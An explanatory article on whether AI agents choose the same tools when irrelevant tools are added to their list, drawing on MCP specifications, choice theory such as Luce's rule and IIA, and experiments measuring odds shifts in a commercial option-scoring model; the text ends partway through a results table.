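# How stable are AI agents' tool choices when the list of available tools changes?

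## How an agent sees its tools, and why the list changes

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model decides what to do next and an ordinary program carries out the decision. The model itself only produces text, so to read a mailbox, query a database or pay a bill, the agent calls tools, which are functions outside the model. Much of an agent's work therefore consists of repeatedly choosing which tool to call next, given the request and the tools available.

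An agent's list of tools rarely stays the same for long. Users connect new services, maintainers rewrite or withdraw old ones, and companies give different staff different permissions. A developer who tests an agent with twelve tools and releases it with thirty has, strictly speaking, tested a different system from the one people use. How much the two systems differ depends on whether the agent still makes the same choices when the extra tools are irrelevant to the request.

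### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a user types "find the invoice Ana sent last week". The host, meaning the program that runs the agent, passes this sentence to the model together with a tool list: the definitions of all the tools the model may choose from at that moment. A tool definition consists of a name, a description in plain language and a parameter schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. A definition for searching mail might look like this:

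```json
{
  "name": "search_email",
  "description": "Search the user's mailbox. Returns matching messages and their attachments.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "sender": { "type": "string" },
      "after":  { "type": "string", "description": "Earliest date, YYYY-MM-DD" },
      "text":   { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The model receives a tool's definition as text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows the template in its developer guide *Define tools*. The definitions go into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, below a sentence telling the model that it has a set of tools for answering the user's question. OpenAI's models work in much the same way. According to Microsoft's documentation, descriptions of functions (OpenAI's usual word for tools) go into the system message and count against the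 number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model can take in.

So the model receives the tool list in the same input as the user's request. Adding a weather tool changes the input to every later choice, including the choice of a tool for finding Ana's invoice. This design doesn't guarantee that those choices will stay the same.

The model answers with a call that names the tool, "search_email", and fills in the arguments: "Ana" as the sender, "invoice" as the text and the first day of last week as the date. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model runs nothing itself. The host reads the call, performs the search, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model with the tool list. The model may then call a second tool, perhaps one that opens the attachment, or it may answer the user. The loop usually ends when the model stops calling tools.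 A single request can thus involve a dozen choices, each made from the list the host sent with that step.

A model sees a tool's metadata but not the code behind it. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* (2026), Li, Qiao and Gao list four parts of this metadata: the name of the server that offers the tool, the tool's own name, its description and its parameter schema. The model may therefore see quite different metadata for tools that do the same job, or similar metadata for tools that do different jobs. In the metadata of 367,174 tools that Li and colleagues examined, 169 records had the name "send_email", with 78 distinct sets of parameters among them.

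Developers can sometimes override the agent's choice by forcing a particular tool, but several of the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an error when a developer tries this, according to Anthropic. On those models, developers can only influence the choice through the prompt and the tool definitions.

### Large catalogues: a retriever and a selector

Sending every definition with every request works for a short list, but the token count grows quickly as the list gets longer. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five common workplace services that together offer 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything.

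Developers with a large catalogue, meaning all the tools a system could offer, therefore split the choice into two stages. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh write the arrangement out formally in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025). Let T be a catalogue of M tools and u the user's request. The retriever gives each tool t a score s(u, t), which measures how closely the tool's text matches the request in meaning or in wording, and passes on the N tools with the highest scores:

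S(u) = the N tools t in T with the highest s(u, t), where N is much smaller than M.

The selector, a language model L, receives this shortlist as its tool list and returns one tool, L(u, S(u)). In most of their experiments, Yeon and colleagues use a catalogue of 300 tools and a shortlist of ten. For Ana's invoice, the retriever might pass on ten tools whose descriptions mention mail, invoices or searching, and the selector would not receive the other 290.

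If a new tool scores too low for the shortlist, the selector's input doesn't change. If it scores high enough, it replaces another tool on the list, because N is fixed. This assumes that each score depends only on the request and the one tool, which is true of some retrievers and only roughly true of others. If the new tool replaces "search_email", the selector cannot choose "search_email". If "search_email" stays on the list and the selector picks the new tool anyway, the error is in the second stage. A user who doesn't get the invoice cannot tell which of these happened.

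Some systems let the model do the first stage itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a search tool that lets the model load rarely used tool definitions only when it needs them, and Anthropic offers something similar. The tool list then grows during the conversation.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools for, say, a mailbox or a code repository. The host contains a client that connects to the server, requests its tool definitions with a "tools/list" message, and runs a tool with a "tools/call" message. Anyone can write a server, and one host can connect to many servers whose maintainers don't know each other. The protocol's developers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits in their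 July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public registry in August.

Because of this independence, two servers may each offer a tool called "search", although a name should be unique within its server. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the host tell them apart, for example by prefixing each name with a server identifier. A host that adds the identifier only when names clash would rename an existing, unchanged tool when its user connects a new server that has a tool with the same name.

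The current revision of the specification, dated 28 July 2026, has fairly loose rules for announcing a change. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server should send a notification when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have opened a channel for notifications and asked for updates about tools. The notification doesn't include the new list or describe what changed, so the client has to send "tools/list" again to find out.

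Every list now comes with a period during which the client can treat it as fresh and use a stored copy. In the specification's example, the period is five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the period a hint and not a guarantee, since the server may change its tools sooner. A model can therefore choose from a list that the server has already replaced. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results*, the proposal behind the rule, explains that without such a period the client cannot distinguish a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second.

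The specification recommends, but does not require, that servers return their tools in the same order each time as long as the set of tools has not changed. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists this recommendation as new since the November 2025 revision. Its stated purpose is to save computation by letting hosts and model providers reuse stored work. The Model Context Protocol draft of the next revision, as it stood in late November 2026, has the same wording. Neither version specifies where a new tool should go in the order or how a host should arrange the tools of several servers. This could matter because, when Li and colleagues offered models several tools that differed only in name, the models often picked whichever came first.

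### How and when the list changes

If a session is one continuous conversation between a user and an agent, the changes sort roughly as follows.

| Change | Effect on the tool list | When it tends to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects a server | All of that server's tools appear at once | Between sessions, or during one if the host allows it |
| A maintainer withdraws a tool, or its server stops working | The tool disappears or no longer runs | At any time |
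| A maintainer rewrites a definition | The tool stays, with different wording or parameters | At any time, usually with a new release |
| Permissions differ | Two users with the same request have different lists | Between users, or during a session if someone gains or loses a permission |
| A filter, retriever or search tool picks tools for each step | The list may differ from one call to the next | During a session |
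| The catalogue grows | The list gets longer or, behind a retriever, its members may change | Mostly between sessions |

Maintainers often rewrite or withdraw tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers and compares each server's first tools with its latest ones. Maintainers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%. In these published packages, they most often edited a tool's description or added a new tool, while changes to parameters were relatively more common on servers that run remotely. Newer versions tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions. These figures cover each server's whole published history, so they can't be read as weekly or monthly rates. Liu and colleagues also tested 1,869 remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%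 in twelve weeks.

The public registry is of little help for tracking such changes. Kraishan points out that it holds no tool definitions, so it doesn't show when a tool is rewritten. It records a server's general description, software packages and network address. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these. This is evidence that the ecosystem changes often, but it doesn't directly measure how many tool definitions changed.

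Permissions and filters can change the list without anyone editing a tool. The Model Context Protocol lets a server return only the tools that a user's credentials allow. Hosts can also filter the list. The Agentic AI Foundation cites a GitHub system for automated coding in which a gateway hides any tool that isn't on a permitted list from the agent. As a result, two colleagues can make the same request to the same agent on the same day, and the model may choose from a different list for each of them.

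Cost and the protocol's rules both discourage some changes to the tool list during a session. Model providers save computation by storing their processing of the beginning of a prompt, and tool definitions come first. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* warns that modifying a definition invalidates everything stored, so a host that wants to limit its costs has reason to keep the list fixed throughout a session.

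The July revision of MCP also stopped servers from changing their tool lists mid-session in response to a call. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal behind this change, gives the example of a database server that shows a tool called "connect_database" and adds "query" and "list_tables" once the model has called it. The server now has to show all three from the start. Yet the documentation of the official MCP Python SDK includes an example in which calling one tool adds another to the running server and notifies subscribers. This seems to conflict with the rule, unless the rule covers only changes confined to one connection.

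Lists can still change during a session for other reasons that Alexander mentions, such as a new server release or a change in the user's plan. Whether the model gets the new list depends on the host. One complaint in a thread on the forum for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is that the editor does not act on change notifications mid-session. One contributor describes servers that show only a "login" tool at first and add the user's own tools afterwards. If the host ignores the notification, the user has to restart the session to get the added tools.

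Some of these changes should alter what the agent does. If the mail server withdraws "search_email", the agent must find another way to Ana's invoice, and if a better tool for finding invoices arrives, switching to it may be sensible. Theories of consistent choice give exact conditions under which a choice should stay the same. For example, suppose the agent has twelve tools on Monday and finds the invoice with "search_email". On Tuesday, the user connects a weather service and a project tracker, then types the same request. "search_email" is still the right tool and its definition is unchanged, but the agent may or may not choose it again.

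## What counts as a stable choice

If the agent calls "search_email" again on Tuesday, its choice has stayed the same after the two new services were added. Calling the project tracker instead may be a mistake, but the change alone doesn't prove it, since the tracker might hold a copy of the invoice. Economists and psychologists have studied the same problem in people for decades, and their conditions for consistent choice apply to tools with little adjustment.

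### Agents that choose without randomness

Suppose an agent always makes the same choice when it gets the same request and the same list. For a fixed request, c(A) is the set of tools on list A that the agent is willing to choose. This set is never empty and usually has one member, but it has more if the agent treats several tools as equally good. *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence* (Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson, 2017) gives the standard conditions that link choices from different lists.

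| Condition | Formal statement | For tools |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (contraction consistency) | If A ⊆ B, then A ∩ c(B) ⊆ c(A) | If the agent chooses a tool from a long list, it also chooses it from any shorter list that includes it |
| Gamma (an expansion condition) | c(A) ∩ c(B) ⊆ c(A ∪ B) | If the agent chooses a tool from each of two lists, it also chooses it from the combined list |
| Beta (an expansion condition) | If A ⊆ B and c(A) ∩ c(B) ≠ ∅, then c(A) ⊆ c(B) | If the agent accepts two tools on a short list, it accepts both or neither on a longer one |
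| Weak axiom of revealed preference | If A ⊆ B and A ∩ c(B) ≠ ∅, then c(A) = A ∩ c(B) | If the agent's choices from the long list include tools from the short one, those are exactly its choices from the short list |

Alpha comes from the statistician Herman Chernoff, beta and gamma from the economist Amartya Sen, and the weak axiom from the economist Paul Samuelson. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, illustrate a failure of alpha with a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on learning that there is also chocolate mousse.

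These conditions matter for prediction because of a theorem Sen proved in 1971. As Brandt and Harrenstein restate it, alpha and gamma both hold exactly when one fixed preference relation explains every choice, so the chooser always takes the options to which it prefers nothing else on the list. The weak axiom, which is equivalent to alpha and beta together, is stronger and holds exactly when the preferences form a complete ranking, with ties allowed. Anyone who knew an agent's ranking of tools for a request could then predict its choice from any list by finding the highest-ranked tool on it.

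Most agents pick one tool at a time, which makes the test simpler. After someone adds a tool x to the list, a consistent agent picks either its old tool or x. To see why, suppose the agent picks y from list A, then picks z after x is added. If z is not x, then z was already on A, so alpha requires the agent to pick z from A as well. But it picked y from A, so z and y are the same tool. Cantone and colleagues list a closely related condition, rho, which requires x to be among the chosen options whenever adding x causes a previously chosen option to no longer be chosen.

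The same reasoning applies when several tools are added at once. On Tuesday, a consistent agent can call "search_email" or any of the tools from the two new services, but it cannot switch to "search_files", which it passed over on Monday. The test also covers removals, because removing a tool that the agent wasn't going to pick should not change its choice.

Alpha is a fairly weak test because it restricts only how choices from different lists relate to each other. An agent that switches from "search_email" to a newly added weather tool passes, although the weather tool can't find Ana's invoice. An agent can even satisfy alpha while choosing badly from every list.

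For an agent that picks exactly one tool, alpha implies the other three conditions. To see why it implies gamma, suppose the agent picks "search_email" from each of two lists but something else from the combined list. That other tool must come from one of the two lists, and by alpha the agent should have picked it there. A developer who tests an agent with one server at a time and then connects all of them is still relying on gamma.

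Sen's theorem assumes a choice from every possible list, but developers try only a few, so an agent can satisfy alpha on every list tested and still be certain to violate it on the next one. Cantone and colleagues give an example that adapts easily to tools. An agent picks "search_email" over "search_files", "search_files" over "search_invoices", and "search_invoices" over "search_email". No two of these choices conflict under alpha. But whichever tool the agent picks from a list of all three, it violates alpha, because it rejects that tool in one of the two-tool lists.

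### Agents that choose with probabilities

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an agent may pick different tools on different runs. Let p(t | A) be the probability that the agent picks tool t from list A for a given request. A developer can estimate this probability by running the request many times and recording each tool's share of the choices.

Regularity is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of another:

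p(t | B) ≤ p(t | A), whenever A ⊆ B and t is on A.

If every probability is 0 or 1, this condition reduces to alpha for an agent that picks one tool. It also limits how much adding x can change the probabilities of the old tools. The probabilities on each list add up to 1, so those of the old tools must fall by a total of p(x | B). If none of them may rise, no single one can fall by more than that total. For example, if the agent picks a new tool in 1% of runs, the probability of any other tool can fall by at most one percentage point.

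Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is stricter. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce formulated the version used here in 1959. It requires the odds between two options, s and t, to be the same on every list that contains both:

p(s | A) / p(t | A) = p(s | B) / p(t | B).

Luce's rule for choice has this property. It gives each tool i a positive strength v(i) that doesn't depend on the list, and the tool's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of all tools on the list:

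p(i | A) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) for all tools j on A).

A new tool increases the total and so reduces every old probability by the same proportion. Luce's rule therefore satisfies regularity too.

IIA also refers to some other conditions. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, focus on a weaker version that requires only that the order of two options stay the same. In voting theory, IIA is a condition on how a group combines its members' preferences.

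Suppose an agent picks "search_email" in 60% of runs, "search_files" in 30% and "search_invoices" in 10%. Someone adds a weather tool, which the agent then picks in 1% of runs. The table compares Luce's prediction with two invented results.

| Tool | Before | Luce's prediction | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_email | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| search_files | 0.30 | 0.297 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
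| search_invoices | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| weather | not on the list | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Luce's rule multiplies each old share by 0.99, which keeps the odds between "search_email" and "search_files" at 2 to 1. In result 1, all of the weather tool's share comes from "search_email". The odds fall to about 1.97 to 1, which breaks IIA, but no old tool's share rises, so regularity holds. A developer would need a huge number of runs to detect a difference this small, and would have little reason to care about it. Result 2 is more serious because adding the weather tool, which gets only 1% of the choices, also moves another 9% from "search_email" to "search_files". The odds fall to about 1.28 to 1, which breaks IIA, and the share of "search_files" rises from 0.30 to 0.39, which breaks regularity as well.

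A developer can't check the ratio if the agent never picks one of the two tools, and will rarely have data from every list. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, derive conditions for the rule that account for both problems.

Luce's rule would describe an agent exactly if the model scored each tool from the request and that tool alone, then divided each score by the total. But adding a tool definition changes the model's input, so it can change every tool's score. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) detected shifts in the odds in a commercial model that assigns a probability to each listed option.

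People don't reliably satisfy these conditions either. Rieskamp and colleagues illustrate a well-established violation of regularity with laptops. One weighs 6 pounds and has a 15-inch display, while another weighs 3 pounds and has a 13-inch display. Adding a third that weighs 3.5 pounds and also has a 13-inch display makes people more likely to choose the 3-pound one, which is now clearly better than one of the alternatives. Researchers have found the same effect in choices among gambles, job applicants and political candidates. The equivalent for an agent would be a new mail-search tool that does less than "search_email" and makes the agent pick "search_email" more often. The agent's choices might even improve, although they would violate regularity.

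### An exact copy of a tool

IIA can fail when two options are near-duplicates, as the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, as Rieskamp and colleagues retell it, a music lover prefers a recording of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony to one of a Debussy quartet. A shop then adds a second recording of the symphony by the same orchestra under a different conductor. The two symphony recordings now share the choices that used to go to one, and the quartet can become the most likely single choice. This changes the odds between the quartet and the original symphony recording, even though the listener's taste is the same.

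The same thing can happen when a user connects two servers that offer the same tool. Suppose an agent picks "search_email" in 60% of runs and "search_files" in 40%, and a new server adds an exact copy of "search_files". Under Luce's rule, the copy has the same strength as the original, so the strengths are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Dividing each by their total of 1.4 gives 0.43 for "search_email" and 0.29 for each file tool. The agent now searches files in 57% of runs instead of 40%, although the copy does nothing new.

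Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972), which doesn't give each option a single overall score, leads to a different prediction. A chooser picks one aspect at random, with more valuable aspects more likely to be picked, eliminates every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option remains. If the aspect is "covers the mailbox", the agent eliminates both file tools and picks "search_email". If it is "covers stored files", the agent eliminates "search_email". No aspect separates the two file tools, so if they split the remaining probability evenly, the probabilities are 0.60 for "search_email" and 0.20 for each file tool.

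| | search_email | search_files | Copy of search_files | Both file tools together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.40 | not on the list | 0.40 |
| Luce's rule | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Rajput and colleagues use the disagreement between Luce's rule and elimination by aspects as a test. Luce's rule predicts that adding the second file tool leaves the odds between "search_email" and the original "search_files" at 1.5 to 1, and halves the odds between "search_email" and the two file tools combined. Elimination by aspects predicts that the odds between "search_email" and the original double, while the combined odds stay the same. For a user who wants the agent to keep searching the same places, elimination by aspects describes the better behaviour, but it violates IIA. Both predictions satisfy regularity.

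Many tools overlap only in part. For three options A, B and C, the formula that Rieskamp and colleagues give for elimination by aspects is

p(A) = [u(a) + u(ab) · p(A | {A, B}) + u(ac) · p(A | {A, C})] / K.

Here u(a) is the value of the aspects that only A has, u(ab) is the value of those that A and B share but C lacks, and K is the total value of all the aspects that tell the options apart. Suppose "search_email" has aspects worth 0.6 that no other tool has, while two similar file tools share aspects worth 0.3 and each has 0.1 of its own. K is then 1.1, so "search_email" gets 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, and each file tool gets (0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5)/1.1, or about 0.23. The share for "search_email" is between the 0.60 it would get if the file tools were exact copies of each other and the 0.43 that Luce's rule predicts. If the tools share no aspects at all, the formula gives Luce's rule. This is consistent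 with the finding by Kohli and Jedidi (2015) that the standard statistical version of that rule is a special case of elimination by aspects.

Assuming IIA where it doesn't hold can reverse a conclusion. Developers train language models partly with a reward model, which learns to score responses from people's choices between them. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, point out that the usual reward models assume IIA. In one of their experiments, each choice was among one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward model learned to score GPT-3.5 higher even when a large majority of people preferred GPT-4. For example, if 70% of people prefer GPT-4's responses and divide their choices evenly among the three, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% that go to GPT-3.5. Someone who read an agent's logs without noticing that two tools were duplicates could make the same mistake.

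### Separating a shift from noise

Suppose an agent picks "search_email" in 90% of runs and "search_files" in 10%. Two runs with the same list will pick different tools with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A developer who runs a set of such requests once before a change and once after it would see about 18% of the choices flip even if the change had no effect.

People are inconsistent in this way too. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment in which 53 participants faced the same hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions. On average, they changed 11% of their decisions between the first two sessions and 9% between the last two.

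To separate a selection shift from run-to-run noise, a developer needs repeated runs with each list. Let p(t) and q(t) be the probabilities of tool t with the old and the new list, using 0 for a tool that isn't on a list. The chance that a run with the old list and a run with the new list pick different tools is the raw flip rate:

F = 1 − Σ p(t)q(t).

The chance that two runs with the same list disagree is 1 − Σ p(t)² for the old list and 1 − Σ q(t)² for the new one. Subtracting the average of these two from F gives a net flip rate:

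net flip rate = F − ½[(1 − Σ p(t)²) + (1 − Σ q(t)²)] = ½ Σ (p(t) − q(t))².

The right-hand side shows that the net rate is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and positive otherwise. In the example with the 18% disagreement, adding an irrelevant tool that leaves the probabilities unchanged gives a net rate of 0. If adding the tool reverses the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the raw rate is 82% and the net rate is 64%.

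Rajput and colleagues correct for noise in much the same way, but they measure changes in log odds. They repeat the measurements for every list, square the change between lists and subtract half the sum of the squared differences between repeats. On artificial data with no real shift, this measure averaged zero. Simply subtracting the size of the noise from the size of the change gave results that were too high on average.

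The net flip rate is good for detecting a shift, but it is easy to misread as the size of the shift because it squares the differences. In result 2 of the weather example, a tenth of the agent's choices have moved, but the net rate is only 0.9%. The raw flip rate is 57%, almost all of it noise. A developer should report the change in each tool's share alongside the net rate.

If the share for "search_email" falls from 0.60 to 0.50 on a single request, the developer needs about 200 runs with each list for that fall to be twice its standard error. The developer can save runs by testing many requests a few times each, but should then work out the net rate for each request before averaging. If the shares were averaged first, a shift towards "search_files" on one request and away from it on another would cancel out.

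### When a changed choice is justified

An agent should be able to switch to a better tool. If someone adds "find_invoice", which searches mail, files and accounts together, the agent should probably use it for Ana's invoice. Alpha and regularity allow this. IIA allows it only if the new tool reduces every old tool's share of choices by the same proportion. That requirement is odd, because a good invoice tool should take more choices from the tools it improves on than from a tool that does something else.

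Tools that work only together cause more trouble. Suppose "search_email" can find Ana's message, but nothing on Monday's list can open the attached PDF. The agent therefore calls "search_accounts", which returns the amount and the due date as text. On Tuesday someone adds "read_pdf", and the agent sensibly starts with "search_email". It has switched from one old tool to another, so it fails the test derived from alpha. It passes if the options are whole plans instead of first steps, because "search the mail, then read the PDF" was not possible on Monday. Formal models often leave such cases out. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) apply their theory of consistent choice to a national budget and acknowledge that its assumptions exclude complementarities between departments.

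A new tool's description can also contain information about the other tools. Suppose the new tool is "rebuild_mail_index", and its description warns that mail searches may miss recent messages until the index is complete. The agent has no reason to call this tool, since it can't find an invoice, but the warning is a good reason to switch from "search_email" to "search_files".

Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Brandt and Harrenstein mention an example of this kind, a modest person who won't take the largest piece of cake. This person may switch from one slice to another when a still larger one is added, which is reasonable but violates alpha.

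Brandt and Harrenstein reply that the modest person is really choosing between combinations of a slice and what it leaves for others. Described this way, the options change whenever the plate does, so the choices are not inconsistent. In the PDF example, first steps were redescribed as plans in the same way. But if someone can redescribe the options after every apparent violation, the conditions no longer rule anything out. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes xү* that choice theorists have no systematic account of when an option remains the same as the list grows, and have relied on intuition and modelling skill.

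Developers have an advantage over economists here because they can run the tools and see which ones return Ana's invoice. They can also decide before a test whether an added tool could do the job, make another tool more useful, or tell the agent something relevant about another tool. A shift in the agent's choices may be justified if the added tool could do any of these things. Otherwise, a shift beyond noise is unjustified, even if the agent still gets the invoice. A weather tool, for example, is unlikely to tell the agent anything useful about where an invoice is, even if it arguably hints at something about its user.

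### Shifts, errors and harmless swaps

Whether an agent's choice changed is a separate question from whether it is wrong. In a hypothetical test, a developer runs an agent with randomness turned off on the same 100 requests before and after adding a server full of irrelevant tools.

| Before | After | Requests | Choice changed? | Wrong afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right tool | Same tool | 80 | No | No |
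| Right tool | Equivalent tool | 5 | Yes | No |
| Right tool | Wrong tool | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong tool | Right tool | 4 | Yes | No |
| Wrong tool | Same wrong tool | 5 | No | Yes |

The agent changed its choice on 15 requests, and 10 of those changes altered whether it was right. Accuracy fell only from 91% to 89% because the four corrections offset most of the six new errors. The new server did not cause the errors on the five requests in the last row.

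The five swaps between equivalent tools are harmless if the user cares only about the result. In the earlier notation, c(A) contained both tools, and the agent picked a different one. Beta allows this if both tools remain acceptable on the longer list. However, the agent's switching between two tools does not make them equivalent. They may charge different prices or send the user's data to different companies, so the developer has to specify what they are equivalent for.

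If an agent chooses with some randomness, the developer can add up the shares of equivalent tools before calculating the net flip rate. In the copy example, elimination by aspects gives a net rate of 4% if the two file tools count separately and 0 if they count as one, since the agent searches files as often as before. Under Luce's rule, the net rate is still about 3% after grouping, because the agent chooses "search_email" less often once the copy is added.

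## Experiments that add one option and measure the odds

One direct way to test IIA is to offer a model two options, add a third, and check whether the odds between the first two change. Rajput and colleagues did this in October 2026 with Jev, a commercial model from the company TypeSafe. Jev reads a passage, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. It writes no text and is not an agent. An experimenter can get the odds directly from these probabilities, but would have to estimate them from hundreds of runs with most agents.

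### How the Jev experiment worked

Rajput and colleagues preregistered the study, meaning they fixed their hypotheses, test questions, added options and analysis code before taking any measurements. They then made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev, which cost $6.79 in total.

The questions came from three public collections of labeled short texts. BANKING77 contains messages from bank customers, each with one of 77 intents, such as reporting a lost card. CLINC150 covers 150 intents from many kinds of everyday request. AG News, which served as a control, contains news stories in four topics. The researchers used 1,000 texts each from BANKING77 and CLINC150, and 500 from AG News.

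For each text, the base question offered only two labels, A and B. A was the correct label, and B was the wrong label to which Jev had given the highest probability in a preliminary run with the full list. Five other versions of the question each added a third option, C, which was a label from an unrelated domain, a random label from the same collection, the label most similar to A, the label most similar to B, or a paraphrase of B.

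Jev's answers can depend on the order of the options, so the researchers asked about A and B in both orders and about A, B and C in all six. Their main comparison puts C last and averages the two orders of A and B, which cancels any advantage of coming first. They measured shifts only on the 647 contested texts (about a quarter of the total), where A and B each got at least 5% of the probability. Their figures for accuracy and changed answers cover all texts.

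The outcome is the log-odds, L = ln(P(A)/P(B)), with 0.005 added to both probabilities because Jev rounds to the nearest hundredth and sometimes returns zero. Adding C changes L by ΔL. Correcting its square for run-to-run noise gives

y = ΔL² − ½(n₂² + n₃²).

Here n₂ is the difference in L between repeated measurements with the two-option list, and n₃ is the same difference for the three-option list. The square root of the average y is the typical size of the systematic shift. For example, if L changes by 0.25 and repeats differ by 0.15, the systematic shift is √(0.0625 − 0.0225) = 0.20.

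### How far the odds moved

All five additions moved the odds by more than noise could explain in both main collections.

| Added option | Typical shift in nats (BANKING77 / CLINC150) | Average shift towards the correct label | Top choice changed (BANKING77) | Newcomer's probability (BANKING77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label from another domain | 0.20 / 0.23 | +0.05 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random label, same collection | 0.20 / 0.21 | +0.03 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
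| Label similar to the correct one | 0.31 / 0.26 | +0.01 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Label similar to the wrong one | 0.32 / 0.24 | +0.10 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong one | 0.52 / 0.43 | +0.36 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

The noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, so a shift of x nats multiplies or divides the odds by e to the power x. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

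| Shift | Odds change by a factor of | 50% becomes | 70% becomes | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 nats | 1.22 | 45% or 55% | 66% or 74% | 94% or 96% |
| 0.5 nats | 1.65 | 38% or 62% | 59% or 79% | 92% or 97% |
| 1 nat | 2.72 | 27% or 73% | 46% or 86% | 87% or 98% |

Adding an unrelated label can turn an even split between two options into 55 to 45, even though Jev almost never picks the unrelated label itself. A shift like this hardly matters when Jev gives one option a 95% probability. This is why most additions changed the top choice on only 5 to 6% of all BANKING77 texts, but on 14 to 16% of the contested ones. Adding the paraphrase changed it on 15% of all texts and 31% of the contested ones.

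When the researchers repeated an identical call, about 1% of the top choices changed, compared with 5 to 6% when they added an option. Part of this large gap may come from the counting method, since a text counts as changed if the top choice differs in either of two orderings. The 5 to 6% also includes texts where Jev switched to the added option, which doesn't violate contraction consistency. These switches matter most for the paraphrase, which took a tenth of the probability.

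In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated these two kinds of change in their test of the same version of Jev. They added one irrelevant option at a random place in each list and counted only the answers that moved from one original option to another. This happened on 3.4% of questions, compared with 1.3% for identical copies of the question. For a second commercial model, Mercury Decide, the rates were 3.5% and 0.7%. So roughly two or three answers in a hundred changed for reasons other than noise or the appeal of the new option.

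Jev must also violate regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot raise the probability of an existing one, although Rajput and colleagues left a formal test to future work. If the new option gets 0.1% of the probability, regularity implies that no old option can lose more than 0.1 percentage points. But a shift of 0.2 nats in the log-odds between two old options split 70 to 30 moves about four points from one to the other, so the probability of one of them rises when the new option is added.

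Adding a third option barely changed accuracy. Jev picked the correct label 85.5% of the time from two options and between 85.3% and 86.1% of the time from three. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have concluded that the additions had no effect.

### Which way the odds moved

Adding a label similar to the wrong answer mostly took probability from the wrong answer, which moved the odds towards the correct answer by 0.10 nats on average. This is the opposite of the laptop effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option after seeing a similar but inferior one. Adding a label similar to the correct answer had no detectable average effect.

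Adding an unrelated label shifted the odds of the correct label by about 0.2 nats on a typical text. The average shift was only 0.05 nats, because the added label raised the odds on some texts and lowered them on others. The average is therefore little help in predicting Jev's answer to a particular text.

The average shift was also larger when the new option came first instead of last. It rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats for a label similar to B, and from 0.36 to 0.57 nats for the paraphrase. The researchers also replaced the option names with neutral ones such as "Option 37" and moved the label text into a description. The shifts were as large as before or larger, so the names alone don't cause them.

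Teng and colleagues found a related pattern in language models they trained to choose among lettered options. They tried ten irrelevant additions per question, placing each at the start, middle and end of the list. On about 12% of questions, at least one of these changed the answer from one original option to another. When additions were placed only at the end, so that the original options kept their letters, the rate was 2 to 3%, though part of that drop may come from having fewer attempts per question. This is a reason to add new tool definitions at the end of the list.

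### A paraphrase of the wrong answer

The paraphrase test compares Luce's rule with elimination by aspects, which make opposite predictions about the effect of adding a copy of an existing option. This table shows Jev's average probabilities on the contested texts from the two main collections.

| | Before | Luce's rule predicts | Elimination by aspects predicts | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.656 | 0.49 | 0.656 | 0.640 |
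| Wrong label | 0.344 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.236 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | not on the list | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.124 |

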